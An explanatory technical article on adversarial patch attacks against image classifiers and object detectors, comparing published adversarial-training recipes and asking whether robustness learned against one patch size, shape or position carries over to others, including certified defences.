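# How well adversarial training against patches carries over to new patch sizes, shapes, positions and printed patches

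## Adversarial patches and adversarial training

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pattern an attacker has optimised to make a computer vision model fail. The attacker can paste the patch into an image file or print it as a sticker and put it in front of a camera. In the older and better-known kind of adversarial example, the attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A patch is visible to people. It leaves most of the image unchanged, but the attacker can alter the pixels it covers in almost any way.

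Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) gave the standard demonstration in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, a widely used image-recognition network, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the same network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker over many random images, positions, sizes and rotations, rather than for that scene, so that it would work more or less anywhere.

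The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. The defender has to choose which patches to train against, usually squares or rectangles of one size, but a real attacker can use different ones. A good score against the training patches therefore matters less than it seems to, unless the resistance carries over to other kinds of patches.

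### Pasting a patch

One formula describes the whole operation:

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,d$$

Here x is the original image, d is the patch content, and m is the mask, a map of zeros and ones with the same height and width as the image. Multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the first term keeps the original pixels where the mask is 0, and the second term supplies the patch's pixels where the mask is 1.

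Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) provide a running example in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*. They pasted patches of 8 by 8 pixels into the 32 by 32 colour images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The mask has 64 ones among 1,024 entries, so the patch covers 6.25% of the image. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attacker chooses 192 numbers as well as the patch's position. An 8 by 8 square fits into the image in 625 places, but Rao and colleagues allowed only the 336 that avoid the central 10 by 10 pixels, so as not to cover the object itself.

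The threat set is all the images an attacker can make from x under such rules. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on defending object detectors, uses the same formula with the looser rule that a human must still be able to recognise the object.

### The training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights w to make its loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that objective. For patches it becomes

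$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{m,\,d}\; L\big(f_w((1-m)x + m d),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum in the training objective is the attack, which finds the patch position and pattern that most increase the loss for a given image and the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep the average loss over the data low even with those patches applied.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so in practice the training alternates between a rough attack and a small correction:

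1. Take a batch of training images and set half of them aside, clean.
2. For each image in the other half, choose a position for the patch. The simplest recipes choose at random; others search for a bad spot.
3. Fill the square with random values and improve them by projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient shows, for each of the 192 numbers, whether raising it would raise the loss. Move every number one small step in the harmful direction, clip anything that has left the allowed range from 0 to 1, and repeat. Rao and colleagues took 25 such steps during training.
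4. Update the weights so that the loss falls on the patched and the clean images together.
5. Go on to the next batch with fresh patches, because the weights have changed and the old patches are out of date.

In symbols, with step size ε, one PGD step is

$$d \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(d + \varepsilon\, m\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_d L),\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The clean half is meant to protect accuracy on ordinary images, and on CIFAR-10 that accuracy did not fall. The normally trained network misclassified 9.7% of clean test images, compared with 9.1% for the network trained against randomly placed patches. Adversarial training against invisible, whole-image changes usually lowers clean accuracy.

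The formulation by Mądry and colleagues is appealing because, if the inner maximum were small for every image, no attack in the threat set could succeed. But this guarantee covers only the threat set, and it depends on PGD finding something close to the true maximum, since a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

### One image or many

The loop above makes image-specific patches, each of which is fitted to one photograph and may be useless on the next. An attacker with a printer usually wants a universal patch, one fixed pattern that works on many images. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) swaps the maximum and the average in the attacker's goal, so that the attacker picks a single pattern to maximize the average loss over all images. If both attackers have the same positions to choose from and search perfectly, a universal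 patch can never cause a higher average loss than patches chosen separately for each image, so the image-specific attack is in theory the harder test. The results from Rao and colleagues fit this, as their image-specific attacks left an undefended CIFAR-10 network wrong on every test image, while a universal patch aimed at one class left it wrong on 74.8%.

Universal patches are hard to train against because finding a good one takes optimisation over many images, and every weight update changes which pattern is best. Reusing a fixed set of patches saves effort, but Metzen and colleagues warn that a model easily overfits to them.

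### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector draws and labels a box around each object it finds, so an attacker has more outputs to change. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes the detector YOLO v2, which divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to push the "stop sign" score below the detection threshold in all of these boxes, wherever the sign appears and however large it looks.

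Patch attacks on object detectors commonly aim either to hide an object or to make the detector report one that isn't there. Eykholt and colleagues hid a real stop sign from YOLO v2 by putting stickers on it. The detector missed the sign in 85% of video frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. They also had preliminary results with stickers that the detector reported as stop signs. A patch can work without touching the object it hides. *DetectorGuard* treats patches on the object, close to it and far from it as separate threats, because earlier attacks had succeeded even with patches far from the object.

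Detectors are trained in much the same way, with patches pasted inside the boxes of known objects. Here too, some objects have to stay clean. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, gave each person in the training images a 25% chance of carrying a patch, because a detector trained on patches too often starts to treat the patch as part of a person and detects people who are not there. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, used a 50% chance and varied the patch's position within the box so that the detector could not infer the box from the patch.

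### Reading the scores

If a classifier gets 90 of 1,000 test images wrong without a patch, and an attacker finds patches that make it misclassify another 270, its robust test error is 36% (360 of 1,000) and its robust accuracy is 64%. The attack success rate, as *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) defines it, leaves out the images that were wrong without a patch, so it is 270 of 910, or about 30%.

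All these figures depend heavily on how thorough the attack was. Rao and colleagues attacked one of their patch-trained networks with 25 PGD steps, the same number as in training, and measured a robust test error of 16.7%. With 1,000 steps, the error on the same network rose to 57.2%. Both attacks used three restarts, meaning that the attack was run again from new starting points and the worst result counted. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD levels off quickly and that restarts make little difference, but they were studying faint changes to the whole image. That finding can't be taken for granted with patches, so a robust test error means very little unless the attack settings are reported with it.

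Object detectors are usually scored by average precision (AP), which penalizes both missed objects and false detections. For example, a photograph might show four people, and a detector might return four boxes that are, from most to least confident, right, right, wrong and right. Each right box is given the share of boxes up to that point that were right: 1, 1 and 3/4. The sum of these shares divided by the four people gives an AP of 69% (benchmarks smooth the calculation slightly). If a patch hides the third person found, AP falls to 50%. If a patch instead makes the detector report a nonexistent person with the highest confidence, AP falls to 44%, even though the detector still finds the same three people.

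On a traffic-light detector without any defence, Metzen and colleagues found that a universal patch lowered recall, the share of real lights found, only from 0.47 to 0.37, but lowered mean AP over the classes of light from 0.41 to 0.09. Most of the damage came from detections of traffic lights that weren't there, so counting only missed lights would have made the detector seem fairly robust.

AP50 scores are not interchangeable with scores that also average over stricter thresholds. AP50 counts a box as right if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%. For the same detector on clean images, *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 65.8% by AP50 and 47.0% by the stricter measure. The paper's attack success rate for hiding can also mislead, because it is one minus the share of all objects found, so objects that the detector would have missed anyway count as successes. By that formula,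 optimised patches scored 62.1% against the undefended detector, only 9.6 points more than the 52.5% scored by patches of plain random noise.

A neutral occluder, such as random noise, covers as much as the patch does but has no optimised pattern. It gives a baseline for the harm from occlusion alone. Bayer and colleagues used grey squares, which lowered their undefended detector's AP from 0.59 to 0.52, and attributed only the loss beyond that to the attack.

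### Six ways for a test patch to differ

Suppose a model was trained against 8 by 8 square patches near the border of the image. An attack can differ from those training patches in six ways, and the first four change the mask m.

The patch can differ in **size**. A 12 by 12 square covers 14% of the image, more than twice the training budget. It can also differ in **shape**. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested adversarial eyeglass frames that cover 6.5% of a face image, almost exactly the share covered in the running example, but in a thin outline across the eyes. The patch can be in another **position**, such as the middle of the image, where this model was not trained on any. The **number** of patches can also change. Four 4 by 4 squares have the same total area as one 8 by 8 square, and Cosgrove and colleagues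 likewise varied the number of patches in their comparison while keeping the total area fixed.

The fifth difference is the **pattern**, the content d. An attacker can run PGD for longer, start it from a piece of a real photograph instead of noise, aim for a specific wrong label, or use a different method. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attack methods, some of which use image generators to produce natural-looking patches.

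The pasting formula no longer holds for the sixth, **physical form**, because the model receives a photograph of d rather than d itself. A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, as Eykholt and colleagues point out, and the patch's appearance in the photograph also varies with angle, distance and lighting. *AdvScene* (2026) adds sensor noise to the list of things a printed patch has to withstand.

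A new patch usually differs from the training patches in more than one way. Eyeglass frames change both the shape and the position. A 12 by 12 patch gives the attacker 432 numbers to optimise, compared with 192 for an 8 by 8 patch, so a larger patch usually also has a more effective pattern. When a patch-trained model fails on such a patch, it can be hard to tell which difference caused the failure.

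### Two hypotheses about what the model learns

There are two rival accounts of what a model takes away from all this training.

One possible explanation is that a model trained against adversarial patches learns to tolerate occlusion. Wu and colleagues observed that adversarial eyeglass frames and stickers on stop signs have little in common except that both cover part of an object with an adversarial pattern, and they designed their training around that shared feature. Cosgrove and colleagues likewise describe a patch as a "maximally difficult" occluder, with its position and texture chosen to do the most harm. A model that coped with the worst possible occluder would have learned to rely on whatever remains visible, so the patch's shape or texture should hardly matter.

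The second possibility is that the model learns to resist the training attack and little else. Lee and colleagues warn that because training patches tend to come in particular places and shapes, the model may become robust only to similar patches and stay vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. For instance, it might learn to discount the kind of texture that 25 steps of PGD produce in a small square.

The two accounts predict the same result for another 8 by 8 square from the same attack, which is the test that most training papers run first. They predict different results for the eyeglass frames. If the model has learned to tolerate occlusion, frames that cover 6.5% of a face should affect it about as little as a square of that area, provided they leave as much of the useful detail visible. If it has learned to resist its training attack, the frames are a new attack, and its results against squares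 don't predict how well it will resist them.

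## How the main training recipes choose their patches

Whether a test patch counts as new depends on which patches the model was trained on. Five published recipes from 2019 to 2025 all put patches into training images and adjust the patterns by following the gradient. They differ a good deal in how they position the patch, whether they carry a pattern over from one image or epoch to the next (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and how far they let a pixel change.

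### Finding the position with a grey rectangle

Wu and colleagues wanted one defence that would work against both eyeglass frames and stickers, so they trained against a simple patch: a single rectangle of fixed dimensions that the attacker can place anywhere in the image, including over the most useful features. They trained some networks to recognise ten people from face photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and others to identify 16 kinds of American road sign from images of 32 by 32 pixels.

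Running PGD at every possible position would be very slow, so they split the attack in two:

1. Slide a mid-grey rectangle over the image, in steps of 5 pixels for faces and 2 pixels for signs, and record the loss at each stop.
2. Leave the rectangle where the loss was highest and run PGD inside it.

A rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels fits inside a face image at 875 such stops. Each stop requires a forward pass (one run of the network from image to output), and every training image needs its own search.

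Wu and colleagues also tried a shortcut that computes the gradient of the loss once, on the unpatched image, and adds up the squared gradients of the pixels the rectangle would cover at each stop. They then test the grey rectangle only at the stops with the highest totals, 30 for faces and 10 for signs. This can miss the worst position, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, while the rectangle replaces the pixel.

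The search uses a plain grey rectangle, so it finds the position where occlusion alone does the most harm. The adversarial pattern is added afterwards, and it may do more harm somewhere else. In the face examples that Wu and colleagues show, the rectangle covered the eyes and upper lip, which also made the faces harder for people to recognise. This kind of training repeatedly hides important features, whatever the network also learns about patterns.

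Size and shape hardly vary. The face rectangles measured 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels, both close to 10% of the image. The sign rectangles measured 10 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels, just under 5%. Each network trained on only one of the two shapes.

On faces, PGD took either 30 steps of 8 brightness levels or 50 steps of 4 levels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. It lowered the network's confidence in the correct label without aiming for a particular wrong one. It could change each pixel value by at most 127.5 levels (255/2), but the paper doesn't make clear what starting point this was measured from. PGD could reach every level from 0 to 255 if it started from the mid-grey rectangle, whose value is 127.5, but it could not make a white pixel darker than mid-grey if it started from the original photograph. For the sign experiments, Wu and colleagues changed the rectangles and the length of the shortlist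 and also tried between 7 and 50 PGD steps, but otherwise kept the same set-up.

### Moving the patch while its pattern changes

Rao and colleagues optimise the position and the pattern together. Their 8 by 8 patch starts as random noise at a random place. In each of the 25 training steps, the attack first changes the pattern by one PGD step. It then tries the patch 2 pixels further up, down, left and right, and moves it in the direction that gives the highest loss. If no direction raises the loss, the patch stays where it is.

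This is hill-climbing with limited room to move. The patch may not touch the central 10 by 10 pixels, which leaves a border 11 pixels wide. Along each side of the image, an 8-pixel patch has room for only one 2-pixel step towards or away from the centre, so it moves mostly along the edges.

Two quirks of the published algorithm limit the search further. The algorithm chooses a direction before checking whether the move would enter the protected centre, so a patch whose best move leads there stays put even if the second-best move is allowed. It also compares the loss after a trial move with the loss from before the latest change to the patch's pattern, so it can accept a move because the pattern improved, even if the new position is no worse for the network than the old one.

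Rao and colleagues saw accuracy drop markedly when occluders could cover the centre of the image, so protecting it was sensible, but their networks never trained with the centre covered. Wu and colleagues placed their rectangles wherever they did the most harm.

Trying all four directions multiplies the number of forward passes by five. Another variant tries one random direction per step, which only doubles the number. Rao and colleagues also trained networks with patches that stayed at a random starting position, and with patches always placed 3 pixels in from the top and left edges. A control network trained on neutral occluders, which were random-valued squares at random positions. Everything else stays the same across these networks, so differences between them reflect only the patches' position or pattern.

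Searching for a position takes computing time that could have gone into optimizing the pattern, so Rao and colleagues also compared the variants with equal compute. With 50 forward passes per image, the attacker can run 50 PGD steps at a fixed or random position, 25 steps with one trial move each, or 10 steps with four trial moves each.

The patch in Rao and colleagues' training is always 8 by 8 pixels. They chose this size because their attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network stopped getting much stronger at about that point. They used the same size for a second set of networks, trained on German traffic signs. Each pixel in the patch can take any value.

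### A pool of universal patches

These two groups discard each pattern after using it. Metzen and colleagues, who defend against universal patches, keep their patterns and go on improving them while the network trains, a method they call meta adversarial training.

For Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes, the pool holds 1,000 patches, or five for each class. Training goes as follows:

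1. Give each patch a target class, going round the classes in turn, and a random step size between 0.0001 and 0.1. For its starting pattern, take a training photograph of the target class and shrink it to the size of the patch.
2. For each training image, draw five patches from the pool, each with a random position, and keep the one that gives the highest loss.
3. Improve that patch with five gradient steps towards its target class. This works much like PGD, except that it starts from the stored pattern.
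4. Update the network's weights on the image with the improved patch.
5. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one.

With p for the stored patch and p′ for the improved one, the last step is

$$p \leftarrow 0.75\,p + 0.25\,p'$$

If a pixel is 0.40 in the stored patch and 0.60 after the five gradient steps, its stored value becomes 0.45. When several images in a batch get the same patch, the stored copy moves towards the average of their improved versions.

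The stored patch moves only part of the way toward the improved patch, which limits how much any one image can affect it. This matters because all five gradient steps use one image and one position, so the improved patch fits that image better than it fits others. Metzen and colleagues accept this because it saves computing time and because so few steps should cause only mild overfitting.

The assigned targets and step sizes are meant to keep the pool varied. Without them, many patches could converge on similar patterns that exploit the same weakness. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, five steps of 0.1 can shift a pixel by half the range, while five steps of 0.0001 can shift it by only about an eighth of one level in an ordinary image file. The random draw makes each factor of ten equally likely, so about a third of the patches have step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.001. Starting from photographs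 also adds variety, and an attacker may well do the same.

The geometry varies much less. Every patch measures 24 by 24 pixels, or 14% of the image, and lies within 26 pixels of the centre. Unlike Rao and colleagues, Metzen and colleagues let the patch cover the middle. Their algorithm also updates the weights on patched images only, instead of leaving half of the images clean.

Metzen and colleagues used a smaller version of the recipe to train a traffic-light detector. They used a pool of 10 patches and an attack with three gradient steps, and did not choose among several draws. The patches started as random noise by default and as pieces of photographs in a variant. Each patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, or 0.45% of the area of a 1,280 by 704 image.

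The patch was placed at random but never overlapped a labelled traffic light, so this detector never trained on patches that covered an object. The patch also moved no more than 512 pixels sideways and 282 pixels up or down from the centre, so no training patch appeared within 96 pixels of the left and right edges or 38 pixels of the top and bottom.

An earlier method, universal adversarial training, is close to a simpler version of the same idea. It keeps a single patch, updates it one gradient step at a time and stores the full result of each step. Metzen and colleagues thought that a model could too easily overfit to one slowly changing patch.

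### One patch for each road sign

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built *REAP*, a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in street photographs, with the perspective and lighting information needed to render a patch onto each sign. They also trained detectors against patches as a baseline defence.

Their training attack is a version of DPatch, which raises the detector's whole training loss, so it can disturb the boxes, the labels and the scores for whether an object is present. Each sign gets its own patch at a random position, and PGD optimizes the pattern for five steps. For one detector, they trained a second version with RP2, which focuses on making the detector mislabel the sign.

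Hingun and colleagues store each pattern and start from it in the next epoch, because five steps from random noise would make a weak patch. By the tenth epoch a pattern may have had 50 steps, although the detector's weights kept changing between epochs. Each stored pattern belongs to one sign, so the patches remain image-specific. Metzen and colleagues also carry patterns forward, but they can use any patch from their pool on any image.

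The paper does not report the size of the training patches. The sizes it gives in inches, such as 10 by 10, are for the test patches. Its attack settings list a "patch and object dimension" of 64 by 64, but this is the resolution at which the attack works and does not indicate how much of a sign the patch covers. The paper therefore leaves unclear whether a 10 by 10 inch test patch was larger or smaller than the patches the detectors had trained on.

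Hingun and colleagues list as an advantage of adversarial training that it makes no assumption about the number or size of patches. The finished detector doesn't depend on a stated patch size, as some defences do. But the training loop still had to use patches of some size, so tests are needed to show whether the detector copes with other sizes.

### Cutting the patch into pieces and adding faint noise

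Li and colleagues designed their recipe, PBCAT, to train detectors that also resist adversarial clothing, whose pattern can cover most of a person. It varies more features of the patch than any of the other recipes. They trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object.

Each object has a 50% chance of carrying a patch. Li and colleagues draw the patch's centre at random from a bell curve around the middle of the object's box, so central positions are the most common. The patch starts as a square whose side is √2/5, or about 28%, of the box's diagonal. For a box of width w and height h, its share of the box is

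$$\frac{s^2}{wh} = \frac{2}{25}\left(\frac{w}{h} + \frac{h}{w}\right)$$

This comes to 16% for a square box and 27% for a box three times as tall as it is wide, roughly the shape of a standing person. The same rule gives different training budgets for objects of different proportions.

Li and colleagues next divide the square into an 8 by 8 grid. They use one backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back to the image, to measure how sensitive the loss is to each pixel. They average this sensitivity over each piece of the grid and keep the 32 pieces with the highest averages. Only those pieces carry the patch pattern, so the patch's area falls to 8% of a square box and 13% of the tall one.

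Wu and colleagues similarly used gradients to shortlist positions, but then checked the actual loss at each one. Li and colleagues skipped that check, so their selection took very little computation.

The remaining pieces do not have to touch, so they may not form a single patch, and their arrangement changes from image to image. As far as their papers show, the other recipes train on regular shapes, so PBCAT is the only one that clearly varies the outline during training.

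The pattern is also much weaker than an ordinary patch. Li and colleagues add it to the photograph instead of pasting it over, and they limit the change to 64 brightness levels (64/255). A pixel with the value 100 can end up between 36 and 164, so the object still shows through. These settings are for the widely used detector Faster R-CNN. For two other detectors, FCOS and DN-DETR, they halve the limit to 32/255 and reduce the side of the square to 20% of the diagonal.

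They also add adversarial noise of the older, nearly invisible kind to the whole image, with a limit of 4/255. Like the patch, this noise follows the gradient. Inside the selected pieces, the two changes add up to at most 68/255.

Li and colleagues use faint noise in place of large patches. Training went badly when they simply enlarged the patches, and they suspect that a large unrestricted patch destroys too much of the object. Faint noise covers the whole image but leaves the object recognisable.

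To reduce computation, this recipe uses a method called free adversarial training. A single backward pass gives the gradients for both the detector's weights and the image, so the recipe updates the detector and the attack at the same time. It goes over each batch eight times. Each pass can change a pixel in the patch by up to 8 levels, so the change can reach its limit of 64 in eight passes. The faint noise can reach its limit in one pass.

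Li and colleagues also start from a backbone (the part of the detector that extracts visual features) that had already been adversarially trained against faint whole-image changes. Some of the finished detector's robustness may come from that earlier training rather than from the patches.

### What the recipes leave fixed

Li and colleagues argue that the older recipes are too slow for detectors, because an image can contain many objects. By their count, the method of Rao and colleagues needs 125 passes through the network per object if it takes 25 steps and tries four directions at each. An image with ten objects would need 1,250 passes for one weight update, compared with one for PBCAT.

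This probably overstates the difference. Trying out positions for one object at a time does take longer with each added object, but a single backward pass gives the gradients for all the patches in an image, so updating the patterns need not slow down in the same way. Li and colleagues also describe the older methods as designed for classifiers, although Metzen and colleagues had trained a traffic-light detector with theirs.

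These recipes focus far more on the patch's position than on its size or number. None of the papers describes deliberately varying the patch size during training. The size does change in PBCAT, but only because it depends on the size of the object's bounding box. The number of patches varies even less. The classifiers were trained with one patch per image, and no recipe deliberately puts two separate patches on the same object.

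| Recipe | Size | Shape | Position | Number | Pattern | Pixel bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Fixed: about 10% of a face image, 5% of a sign image | Rectangle or square, one shape per network | Where a grey rectangle raises the loss most, anywhere in the image | One per image | New for each image, no target class | 255/2 |
| Rao and colleagues | Fixed: 8 by 8 pixels, 6.25% of the image | Square | Random start, then 2-pixel moves; never over the central 10 by 10 pixels | One per image, on half of the images | New for each image, no target class | Any value |
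| Metzen and colleagues | Fixed: 14% of the image (classifier) or 0.45% (detector) | Square | Random shift from the centre; never over a traffic light (detector) | One per image | From a pool of 1,000 or 10 universal patches, each with its own target class | Any value |
| Hingun and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Random | One per sign | Specific to each sign, carried over from the previous epoch | None stated |
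| Li and colleagues (Faster R-CNN) | Side √2/5 of the box's diagonal, then half of the area | 32 of 64 square pieces, in varying arrangements | Random, around the middle of the object's box | One per object, with a 50% chance | Updated together with the weights, no target class | 64/255 in the patch, plus 4/255 over the whole image |

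## What robustness to one set of patches guarantees about another

None of the five recipes trains on every kind of patch an attacker might use. For some new patches this makes no difference, because an attacker with the training patch could already have made the same images.

### Patches that fit inside the training square

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph correctly whatever pattern an attacker puts in a square of s by s pixels, and wherever the square goes. Then no smaller or irregular patch that fits inside such a square can fool the classifier on that photograph, because an attacker with the whole square could make the same image by filling the rest of the square with the photograph's own pixels.

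In the notation of the pasting formula, let m be the mask of the square, and let m′ and d′ be the mask and pattern of a smaller patch inside it. The attacker fills the square with

$$d = m'd' + (1-m')\,x$$

and the result is the image with the smaller patch:

$$(1-m)\,x + m\,d = (1-m')\,x + m'd'$$

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, make this argument for defences that come with a proof. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, put it in general terms. They write S(x) for the training threat set and T(x) for the test threat set, and call the attacker "foreseen" if T(x) lies inside S(x). In that case

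$$\max_{x' \in T(x)} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y)$$

because a maximum over fewer images can't be higher. If T(x) is strictly larger than S(x), the inequality turns round. The test attack then does at least as much damage as the training attack, and nothing limits how much more it does. If the two sets merely overlap, neither inequality holds.

The guarantee applies only to images on which the classifier withstands the square. Low loss on patched training images doesn't establish that the classifier will withstand it on new photographs, so Dai and colleagues treat the gap between training images and new images separately.

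### The arithmetic on a 224-pixel image

One of the training patches that Wu and colleagues used on faces is a 70 by 70 pixel square in a 224 by 224 image, which covers about 9.8% of the image. Squares that cover 15%, 20% and 25% have sides of about 87, 100 and 112 pixels. None of them fits inside the training square, so robustness to them does not follow from the inclusion argument. If the network resists them, it has generalised beyond its training.

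An upright patch fits inside the training square if neither its width nor its height exceeds 70 pixels. Its area doesn't settle the matter:

| Test patch | Share of the image | Fits inside a 70 by 70 square? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 by 50 square | 5.0% | Yes |
| 50 by 50 square, turned by 45 degrees | 5.0% | No, it is 71 pixels across |
| 71 by 71 square | 10.0% | No |
| 100 by 50 rectangle | 10.0% | No |
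| Strip of 100 by 2 pixels | 0.4% | No |
| Two 20 by 20 squares, side by side with a 30-pixel gap | 1.6% | Yes |
| Two 20 by 20 squares, side by side with a 100-pixel gap | 1.6% | No |

The 100 by 50 rectangle is the other shape Wu and colleagues trained on. Neither training shape fits inside the other, so even perfect robustness to one would not guarantee any robustness to the other.

Thin frames show most clearly that a patch can have less area than the training square and still not fit inside it. The adversarial eyeglass frames cover 6.5% of the image, or about 3,260 pixels, while the training square covers 4,900. To fit inside that square, the frames would have to fill two-thirds of it, which an outline with two large eye openings doesn't do. If the frames are 150 pixels wide, for example, the smallest square that contains them covers 45% of the image. A 150 by 50 rectangle, which covers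 only 15%, might also contain them, so a guarantee for glasses would be much easier to get from wide rectangles than from squares.

### Where the premises fail in practice

The argument needs a classifier that withstands every pattern at every position. None of the recipes establishes this, and some don't even attempt it.

Li and colleagues let the training patch change each pixel by at most 64 brightness levels. Because the attacker can leave pixels unchanged, the threat set also includes smaller patches that stay within this limit. Ordinary stickers usually exceed it. For example, a white sticker on a dark surface changes the pixels by far more than 64 levels.

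Rao and colleagues never patch the central 10 by 10 pixels of their images, so their training guarantees nothing about a patch that touches this region, even a single-pixel patch. Similarly, the traffic-light detector of Metzen and colleagues was never trained with a patch on top of a light.

**Skipped positions.** Wu and colleagues move their rectangle 5 pixels at a time on faces. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, work out what such gaps cost for a different kind of defence, which covers parts of the image with masks at test time and needs at least one mask to hide the whole patch. A patch may start up to s − 1 pixels after the edge of the nearest mask, where s is now the step between masks. Masks with a side of k pixels therefore hide every patch with a side of up to

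$$k - s + 1$$

The same calculation applies to training squares. A 70-pixel square that moves in steps of 5 pixels contains every square patch of up to 66 pixels, or 8.7% of the image instead of 9.8%. On the road signs, a 7-pixel square that moves in steps of 2 contains every square patch of up to 6 pixels, or 3.5% of the image instead of 4.8%. Even these figures overstate what the training covers, because Wu and colleagues run PGD at only one position per image, the one where a grey rectangle did the most harm.

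Robustness to universal patches of 24 by 24 pixels doesn't guarantee robustness to universal patches of 23 by 23. An attacker who can fit a patch to a photograph can make it act as a smaller patch by copying the photograph's own pixels into the extra area. A universal patch is the same on every image, so it can't match the background of each one.

Training on image-specific patches avoids this problem and also covers universal patches of the same size and in the same positions. Rao and colleagues found that their most robust CIFAR-10 network had a 9.1% error rate against a universal patch aimed at one class, close to its 8.8% on clean images.

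Weak training attacks are the most serious problem, because they affect even patches identical to the training patches. The same network had a robust test error of 24.4% against an attack with 50 PGD steps and three restarts. The error rose to 45.1% when Rao and colleagues counted the worst result over 33 longer runs. The premise that the network is robust to the training patches is therefore false for at least 45.1% of the test images and unproven for the rest, since a stronger attack might succeed.

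Inclusion can also reveal weak attacks. On German traffic signs, Rao and colleagues found that an undefended network's error dropped slightly when the patch grew to 11 by 11 pixels. A perfect attacker could not do worse with the larger patch, because every smaller square that avoids the protected centre fits inside an 11 by 11 square that also avoids it. The drop must therefore come from the attack's search for effective patches. Rao and colleagues suggest that large patches had too little room to move.

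### What a real guarantee costs

The premise can be proved instead of assumed. For each patch position, Chiang and colleagues let every pixel in the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and calculate the range of values that each layer of the network could then produce. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case at every position, no patch of that size can change the label. Their best CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy (the share of images with such a proof) of only 30.3% for 5 by 5 patches, which cover 2.4% of the image. Its accuracy on clean images was 47.8%, far below that of an ordinary network.

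Test-time masking reduced clean accuracy much less. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against a square covering 2% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. However, this guarantee applies to the whole masking procedure and doesn't show what a network learns from adversarial training.

Chiang and colleagues also calculated new certificates for shapes that don't fit inside the training square. When they replaced the 5 by 5 square with a straight line of 25 pixels, certified accuracy fell only from 30.3% to 29.0% on CIFAR-10, but from 59.7% to 32.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The patches had the same geometry on both datasets, so geometry alone can't predict whether robustness will carry over to a patch that doesn't fit inside the training patch.

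Certificates for one patch don't automatically extend to two. *MRCert* (2026) explains that defences like PatchCleanser, which apply up to two masks at once to recover the right label from an image with one patch, need up to four for an image with two. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a test on 5,000 ImageNet images with a total patch area of 1%. After suitable changes to the masks, certified accuracy fell slightly when the patch could be any rectangle, and somewhat more when there were two squares.

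### Theory for attacks outside the training set

When inclusion fails, a guarantee has to come from some property of the network. The one that Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 is "variation", which measures how far an attack can move the network's internal features. With h(x) for the features of image x,

$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert\Big]$$

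They prove that if T contains S, the average worst-case losses satisfy

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T)$$

where ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output, and σ how fast the output can change with the features. The reason is simple. The worst image in S and the worst image in T both belong to T, so their features differ by no more than the variation over T.

Most of this applies to patches too, because the theorem doesn't restrict what the attacker changes. The test squares can be larger than the training squares, as long as T also includes all smaller squares. For eyeglass frames, T must include both the squares and the frames. But the theorem requires the variation over T, which a defender can't measure without knowing the test patches.

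To get round this, Dai and colleagues look for an "expansion function", a rule that limits the variation over T whenever the variation over S is small. They prove that one exists for linear features and certain bounded whole-image changes. A similar limit holds for patches in a linear model. Four 70 by 70 squares can cover a 112 by 112 square, and the effect of the large patch is the sum of the effects of its four pieces. The large patch can therefore move the features at most four times as far from their clean values as the small one can. The variation grows at most eightfold, because it compares two attacked images and the features of each can move that far.

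The rule can fail completely for image classifiers, because they aren't linear. For example, a feature might change only when two pixels 100 columns apart both turn magenta, in photographs that contain no magenta. A 70-pixel square can't cover both pixels, so the feature's variation over the training set is zero, but a 112-pixel square can cover both and change the feature. No expansion function exists here, because it would have to turn zero into a positive number. Real networks may not contain such features, but patch training doesn't rule them out.

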